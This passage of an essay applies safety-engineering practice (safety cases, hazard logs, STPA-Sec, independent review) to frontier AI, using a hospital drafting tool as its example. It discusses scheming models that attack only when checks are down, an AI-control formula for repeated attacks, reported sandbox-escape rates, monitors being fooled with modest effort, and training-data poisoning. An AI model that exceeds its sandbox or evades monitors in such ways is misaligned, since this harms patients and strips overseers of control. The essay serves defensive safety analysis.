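The commenter Orpheus16 argued that requiring companies to show that their risks are acceptable would push them to do more safety research, whatever other industries do. Richard Ngo worried about how a regulator would enforce such a requirement. A law that lists specific precautions is inflexible, but everyone knows what the regulator has to check. If the law requires only a safety case that satisfies the regulator, politicians can press the regulator to accept it.

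Another commenter, William_S, compared AI safety cases with the calculations before the first nuclear test, which showed that the explosion was unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. He thought that most of the remaining risk came from a possible mistake in the calculations, and expected AI safety cases to be less reliable. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a million. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that its reasoning is wrong, and that the chance of a catastrophe would then be 10%. The overall risk is:

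0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001

That is 1 in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. Safety cases for reactors have the same problem, though nuclear engineers have had decades of operation to find their mistakes.

### Could companies make the case in time?

Ryan Greenblatt, who prefers risk reports to safety cases, made a more practical argument in January 2025. He asked whether a company developing AI that could replace nearly everyone who does intellectual work could show that the existential risk from the company, over its whole lifetime, was below about 0.25%. If such AI arrived within four years, he put the chance that companies would succeed at under 20%.

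One obstacle is theft. The company would have to protect its model weights from the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, which Greenblatt thought no company was likely to manage in that time. The other is scheming. Even if all the evidence turned out favourable, which he considered about 15% likely, he might still see a 3% chance that the model was scheming. Getting from there to 0.25% would take another reduction of about twelve times:

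3 ÷ 0.25 = 12

The company could try to do this by monitoring and restricting the model so that it could do little damage even if it were scheming. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that the company could not achieve even a tenfold reduction at a cost it could bear.

He estimated that, on optimistic assumptions, earlier AI systems might add the equivalent of six years of work to the research. But five of those years would come from systems so capable that the company would first have to show that they weren't sabotaging it.

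Greenblatt also expected companies to carry on without a safety case, because a pause might last for years and ruin them commercially. He thought a relatively responsible company often shouldn't pause, since it could use its models to reduce the danger from its competitors. He would therefore put less effort into tests that are useful only in a safety case, and more into research that could produce clear evidence of danger or help a developer in a hurry choose better precautions.

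His percentages are personal guesses, but the argument doesn't depend much on their exact values. It depends more on governments not intervening, and he acknowledged that someone more optimistic about regulation might reach a different conclusion. If the US Congress passed one of the proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, a company without a convincing argument might no longer be free to continue.

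Greenblatt's argument is also about extreme risks from very capable AI. The hospital isn't in a race, and it can refuse to use the drafting software until it has a convincing safety case.

### Safety cases that allow for an attacker

Engineers had studied deliberate attacks for years before this debate. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud argue in *Security-Informed Safety* (2013) that a system must be secure to be safe. They describe safety as protecting the environment from the system and security as protecting the system from the environment, and note that safety standards already require analysts to consider malevolent actions. In their view, an attacker doesn't change the hazards but may change how likely they are to cause an accident. For example, a patient leaving the hospital with the wrong dose on their medication list is a hazard whether an old note or a hacker caused the error.

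Bloomfield and colleagues went through an outline safety case for a small device, such as an infusion pump, and asked how an attacker would affect each claim. Here are four of their points, with hospital examples.

| Claim | What an attacker changes | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The system works safely | The safety case must state who might attack and with what resources | Criminals who want a ransom, or an employee with a grudge |
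| It will stay safe | Attackers improve, so protection weakens over time | The hospital reviews the software's defences every year |
| The delivered system matches the one that evaluators tested | Someone may have altered it on the way | The hospital confirms that it has received the version the supplier tested |
| The evidence is reliable | A tool may insert malicious code or deliberately hide what it finds | A second model that checks the drafts may leave errors unreported |

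They also wrote that it would be "problematical" to show that security risks meet the ALARP rule, which weighs the cost of each safety measure against its gain. One likely reason is that the gain from a new lock depends on what burglars do next. The tolerable level of risk may also change. The security engineer Ross Anderson notes in his lecture slides *Safety and Security* that people's appetite for risk is different when there is an adversary.

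Shlegeris underestimated how widely industry had adopted security assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably secure. The car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, requires them. Mohamad (2023), in *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, identified 13 regulations, standards and guides for the car industry that require or suggest such cases.

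He was right that the methods were immature. *Security Assurance Cases* (Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato, 2020) reviewed 51 papers and found that they offered little practical help with building and maintaining a security case. Only 12 of the papers had an author from industry. Mohamad later found that companies mostly left security evidence to individual teams, with no framework for the whole organisation.

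STPA also has a security version, STPA-Sec. Analysts follow the same steps but include deliberate actions when they look for the causes of an unsafe control action. If the hospital's doctor signs a list with the wrong dose, the screen may have been out of date, or somebody may have altered the record. In either case, the dose on the list must match the current prescription, and the analysts can write that requirement before they know who might attack.

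Analysts have used STPA-Sec or extensions of it on a small reconnaissance drone and on autonomous mining systems. But *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) reports that STPA-Sec offers little guidance on security concepts. Carreras Guzman, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method*, knew of only a few empirical studies that tried to compare methods for analysing safety and security together.

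Progress since then has been slow. *From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), a review of 213 publications, concludes that researchers still don't understand well how safety and security affect each other. That year, a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) was still considering how to include security in safety analysis.

Most of this work is also about human attackers, whereas a scheming model would be part of the system. Bloomfield and colleagues don't address this case directly, but they do warn about tools that hide what they find. An AI company faces that problem when it uses one model to monitor another and the two might cooperate.

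### Is a hostile model speculative?

Khlaaf and Myers West would object to the premise that AI systems may act against their operators. In 2025 they criticised AI safety researchers for the "speculative ascription of autonomy to foundational models", meaning general-purpose ones. They argued that safety frameworks cannot use claims about speculative capabilities because nobody can verify those claims.

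Tests have already shown some of this behaviour. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), a Help Net Security article, gives figures from Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment). Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

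The figures don't show that either model was working against Anthropic. A model may use a password only because it helps finish the task. A real sandbox should also be harder to leave. And models are getting better at recognising tests, so it is hard to know how often they would do the same in ordinary use. But an engineer can set a limit without knowing a model's motive. The hospital could require the software to read only the records of the patient whose list it is drafting, and testers could count the violations.

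Acting outside set limits is therefore observed and measurable behaviour, so Khlaaf and Myers West's reason for leaving it out of safety frameworks no longer applies. Their own position also allows for such behaviour, because they list security-informed safety among the fundamental requirements for safety-critical systems. It remains speculative that a model would hide a long-term plan and carry it through to a catastrophe.

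### What an adversary changes

Failure rates lose much of their meaning when a system can choose when to fail. Suppose the hospital's model writes 100,000 drafts, and the dose check stops every wrong dose except during ten drafts, when it is down for maintenance.

| | Wrong doses | Wrong doses that get past the check |
|---|---|---|
| A model that makes random errors in 1% of drafts | 1,000 | 0.1 on average |
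| A model that detects when the check is down and gives a wrong dose only then | 10 | 10 |

The second model has an error rate 100 times lower, but 100 times as many of its wrong doses get past the check. Years of service without an accident are also weak evidence, because a hostile model may not yet have had a good opportunity to act against its operators.

Calculations that assume independent barriers suffer as well. By chance, the tank's electronic shutdown fails 1% of the time, and it fails together with the relief valve only 0.02% of the time. Suppose a saboteur also has only a 1% chance of disabling the shutdown, but anyone skilled enough to do that has a 50% chance of disabling the valve too:

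0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

That is 0.5%, 25 times the figure for chance failures. Bloomfield and colleagues also warned that attackers are likely to undermine the independence of safety barriers.

Numbers can still be useful if analysts design them for an adversary. Shlegeris works on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing serious damage even if they try to get around their safeguards. He often assumes that the model knows exactly which safeguards are in place and that all its copies can coordinate. In a simplified version of the problem, each attack succeeds, gets the model caught or fails unnoticed. If the model keeps attacking until it succeeds or somebody catches it, its chance of winning is:

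*s* ÷ (*s* + *c*)

where *s* is the chance that a single attack succeeds and *c* is the chance that somebody catches the model. If *s* is 1% and *c* is 9%, the model wins 10% of the time, although each attack has only a 1% chance of success. If the company raises *c* to 99%, the model wins only 1% of the time. The formula assumes that the company stops a model once it has caught it. Shlegeris thinks that some developers might keep using a model that was obviously scheming.

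Other parts of safety engineering remain useful even when a person or system is trying to cause harm. The hospital has to define its system before it can work out what an attacker could reach, including the record system and the printer. Traceability means linking each requirement to a hazard and to the evidence that the system meets the requirement. If someone finds a way around the dose check, the hospital can use these links to find which claims relied on it, and suspend the software until it can support those claims another way.

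Independent review matters more when the system might mislead its developers. The reviewers then have to be independent of the model as well as the company. If the model wrote the tests or summarised the results, reviewers need to check records that it could not have changed.

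## What would it take to apply safety engineering to AI properly?

Most of the engineers' criticisms stem from a missing document or a duty that nobody took on. The checklist below draws on the documents that reviewers asked for in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* and adds duties for people outside the company. An "operator" is an organisation that puts a model to a particular use, such as the hospital.

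### Nine documents and duties

| Document or duty | Who produces it | What it must contain | What counts as failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and environment description | The developer for its own service, the operator for each use | Model version, tools, filters, users, permitted tasks, and the people who oversee it | A reader can't tell whether a given use is covered |
| List of losses | Developer or operator, with the people exposed to the danger | Every outcome to avoid, and any that the analysts chose to leave out | A known harm is missing and nobody has explained why |
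| Hazard log | A named safety manager | Each hazard with its causes, severity, controls, owner and current status | A hazard has no owner, or an incident adds nothing to the log |
| Tolerable-risk criteria | A regulator or other public body | A limit for each kind of harm, and the proof required | The company chose the limit, or changed it after seeing the results |
| Safety requirements | The engineers who analysed the hazards | At least one testable requirement for each hazard | Nobody can test the requirement or trace it to a hazard |
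| Evidence | Developer and operator | Test methods, results and uncertainty for each requirement | The results come from another model version or another use |
| Safety case with defeaters | The organisation that decides to release or use the system | The argument from the evidence to the limit, and every known doubt | Nobody has answered a doubt or accepted the risk it leaves |
| Independent review | Assessors whom the company cannot silence | What they examined, what they could not see, and their verdict | A refusal would change nothing |
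| Triggers for reopening the case | The owner of the safety case | The changes and incidents that require a new assessment, and who can stop the system | The system changes and nobody reassesses it |

The developer and the hospital using the software each need a safety file, because only the developer knows how it trained the model and only the hospital knows who will read the lists. If the developer won't share its test results, the hospital has to run its own tests or not use the software.

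The hazard log also has to record dangers that the safeguards create. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a developer that can't remove every text about weapons from its training data, so it trains the model on human ratings to refuse dangerous requests, then trains it to reason about safety rules before answering. Training on human ratings can make a model more sycophantic, so somebody has to decide whether the protection justifies that risk.

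Some of the evidence has to be about the company. Test results for one version may not hold for the next, so the company must show that it controls changes. Some AI safety researchers have implied that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest the opposite. This seems right, because the less anyone understands a model, the more its safety depends on the people who watch it.

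### What developers publish in late 2026

Anthropic publishes risk reports and Google DeepMind has published a safety case, so the two are useful to compare. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out its thresholds and what a developer should be able to argue at each one. The company's August risk report applies the policy to catastrophes involving misaligned models, automated research, and chemical or biological weapons.

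Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from levels of capability. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the framework's stronger security standard but calls its new governance section thin. In an earlier version, Google DeepMind (2025) said a corporate body would have to approve a safety case before general release. The company's published safety case dates from May 2025, so some entries below may not describe its current practice.

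"Present" means the public record contains most of what the checklist requires. "Absent" means it contains almost none of this, although the company may hold the document privately.

| Item | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| System and environment | Partial. Anthropic describes its monitoring and sandboxes for internal use | Partial. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found a description of the tested models but no system boundary |
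| Losses | Partial. Anthropic covers catastrophes only | Partial. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found examples of severe harm but no threshold |
| Hazard log | Partial. Anthropic assesses several pathways to catastrophe but publishes no running log | Absent. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found none |
| Risk criteria from outside | Absent. Anthropic sets its own thresholds | Absent. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the company relies on internal judgement |
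| Derived requirements | Partial. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" at each threshold, without a pass mark | Absent. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found no requirements linked to the tests |
| Evidence | Present. Anthropic reports tests of its models and its monitoring | Present. Google DeepMind publishes test results and plans for safeguards |
| Safety case with defeaters | Partial. Anthropic gives claims and limitations in a risk report | Partial. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found a clear argument with unanswered doubts |
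| Independent review | Partial. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed one section, but Anthropic could have vetoed publication | Partial. Google DeepMind involves outsiders "where required or appropriate" |
| Triggers | Partial. Anthropic raised a risk rating from "very low" to "low" after incidents | Partial. Google DeepMind said it would update safety cases after release |

OpenAI's system cards also contain evidence, and METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI's models therefore also receive at least partial independent review.

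The largest gap at both companies in the table is the lack of a limit set by somebody else. Anthropic's August report includes thresholds for automated research and novel weapons that the company revised itself. Until February 2026, its policy committed it to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The policy now separates the company's plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It argues that if only the careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

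GovAI thinks such honesty is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep, but worries that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. An engineer could accept Anthropic's reasoning and conclude that the limit has to bind every developer, which no single company can arrange. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which safety arguments are adequate. It suggests that standards bodies or auditors could do some of this work through voluntary schemes until governments set up such a system.

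Independent review is further along, but Anthropic still controls much of it. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before release under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Since April, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. According to the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not requested an outside review for the August report. Jurkovic and colleagues expect METR's future reviews to have different terms, following a later Anthropic announcement about independent evaluators.

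### Standards for machine learning

Several standards and guides already adapt these duties to machine learning, mostly for models that do one job in one kind of product. The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from 2021, has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Engineers use it after they have analysed the whole system. If that analysis shows that a car must brake for pedestrians, they work out how early and how reliably the model must detect one. They decide what the training images must include, such as people at night or half hidden by parked cars. At each stage they write the matching part of the safety case. The hospital could follow some of this, but would get stuck at the data stage, because its supplier chose the training data for a general-purpose model and may not disclose it.

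UL 4600, published in the United States in 2020, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address, but doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, fits AI components into the car industry's existing safety standards.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, covers functional safety and AI across industries. It is a technical report, so it gives guidance rather than requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assure the first using existing functional safety standards and the second using additional methods. No known set of methods is enough for the third. A large language model that performed a safety function would probably belong to the third class. ISO and IEC intend the successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to add requirements.

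None of these was written specifically for general-purpose models. York's 2025 BIG argument does include them. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument weighs safety alongside concerns such as privacy and fairness, combines technical and social evidence, and builds on established safety practice. But it is a pattern for writing a safety case, so it does not set a pass mark. In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues reported that no established risk-management standard for general-purpose AI existed, and that even IEC 63187, a newer systems-based standard still in development, is not seen as fully covering such models.

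Developers can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written as if by an imaginary AI company. It has sections on test quality, monitoring after release, outside assessors, and who is responsible for each risk.

Engineers and AI researchers disagree about how fixed such rules should become. Clymer and colleagues suggest turning safety case arguments into hard standards. Feakins and colleagues object that a safety case is supposed to change with the system and its context, though they too want more standards. The two approaches could be combined, with a standard specifying how to test for a known danger and the safety case explaining why that test is enough for a particular use.

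### The hospital's file

Here is a short version of the hospital's file, with two hazards from its log. The figures are made up.

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| System and environment | One version of the model, the record system, the software checks and the printer; adults leaving two named wards; a doctor signs every list |
| Losses | Death or serious injury; a stranger reading a patient's data; humiliation of a patient |
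| Hazard log | **A:** a patient leaves with a list that gives a different dose from the current prescription. **B:** a patient leaves with a list that omits a blood thinner that doctors paused for an operation and want restarted. The chief pharmacist owns both |
| Tolerable risk | The health regulator allows each hazard in at most one in 100,000 of the lists where it could arise |
| Requirements | **A:** software withholds any draft whose doses differ from the prescriptions. **B:** the model omits the drug in at most one in 20,000 drafts, and doctors notice at least 80% of the omissions |
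| Evidence | **A:** engineers have checked the comparison software and tested it with wrong doses. **B:** doctors noticed 180 of 200 planted omissions. The model's own omission rate is **blank** |
| Safety case and defeaters | **A:** complete, provided the prescriptions are up to date. **B:** incomplete |
| Independent review | A pharmacist and a safety engineer from another hospital, who can refuse approval |
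| Triggers | A new model version, another ward, a change to the record system, or either hazard reaching a patient |

The hospital can complete the file for hazard A without understanding the model, because ordinary software can compare two doses. For hazard B, the paused drug isn't among the current prescriptions, so the model has to find it in a sentence such as "restart warfarin after the clinic visit". No simple rule can check whether the model has found it.

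The requirement for the model follows from the limit. If doctors miss up to 20% of omissions, the model's rate can be at most:

0.00001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.00005

That is one in 20,000. To show a rate this low with 95% confidence, the hospital would need about 60,000 drafts in a row without an omission. A pharmacist would have to compare each draft with the patient's notes. At ten minutes a draft, that would take 10,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model by then.

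Even 60,000 good drafts would only be evidence about notes like those in the test, because nobody can yet read a large network's weights well enough to predict how it would handle an unusual sentence. The model may also have learned something from its training data that ordinary tests won't reveal. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 malicious training documents could make a model behave badly in response to particular prompts.

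The hospital can avoid the problem by having doctors record paused drugs in a separate field. Software can then compare that field with the draft, which makes hazard B as easy to control as hazard A. The hospital also relies on the model for less. A developer whose customers use its model for thousands of different tasks can't redesign all those tasks this way.

### What can start now

Developers could produce much of the checklist without new science. They can describe their systems, list the losses they have considered, give each hazard an owner, and decide in advance which changes will reopen the safety case. They can also test their oversight. In METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors "with modest effort", but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.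 A developer can include both results in a safety case, since the second shows how much the protection depends on being able to read a model's reasoning.

Developers can also tighten their control of changes. Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after researchers trained them further to write insecure code. So after any retraining, a developer has to repeat even the tests that seem to have nothing to do with the change. If the hospital's supplier retrained its model to write in plainer English, the hospital should still check the doses.

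Engineers need new methods to get two kinds of evidence. The first is about what a network has learned, which would let them draw conclusions about situations they haven't tested. Feakins and colleagues point to research on the internal workings of models as a possible source, but so far it offers only a qualitative understanding, and the missing entry in the hospital's file is a rate. The second is about how often a model does something very rare, which engineers would have to estimate without waiting for it to happen.

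Both will become harder to get if AI systems do much of the work of assessing risk. Anthropic's policy warns that models might then manipulate much of the key evidence. It recommends very high standards of proof but doesn't say how anyone would meet them.

### Delay, paperwork and a shortage of assessors

The most obvious requirement is time. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took three months. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so a three-month review that started when Mythos 5.1 came out would have ended after its replacement was released.

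Reviewers could save time by starting their review during development and sending a safety case back as soon as they find a basic document missing. Anthropic also suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so a developer wouldn't need a new one for each release. This would work for small updates, but the developer would have to show that each new model belongs in the category, and a model with a dangerous new ability might not.

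A company could also fill in all nine entries without making anything safer, as happened with the Nimrod's safety case. A useful check is whether the file has ever changed a design or delayed a release. The hospital's file would pass, because it led to a new field in the record system. Reviewers also need the power to stop a release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* rejected one of Anthropic's arguments, but Anthropic's policy is voluntary, so that rejection could not by itself stop a release.

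The shortage of assessors is probably less serious for frontier developers than it sounds. Suppose that 12 companies each release four major models a year, and that each review takes four months of one person's work, as one round of the DeepMind review did. The total is:

12 × 4 × 4 = 192 months

That is 16 people working full time, or 48 if every safety case needs three rounds. Finding people with the right skills is harder than paying for them. The DeepMind reviewers noted that AI safety evaluation has no equivalent of the competence requirements for safety staff in other industries.

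Operators would need many more assessors. If 5,000 hospitals used the drafting software and each needed a month of an assessor's time every year, they would need more than 400 assessors. Hospitals with the same software could share most of the file, including the tests of the model and the dose comparison. Each hospital would still have to check its own wards and record system, and find out whether its doctors notice a missing drug.
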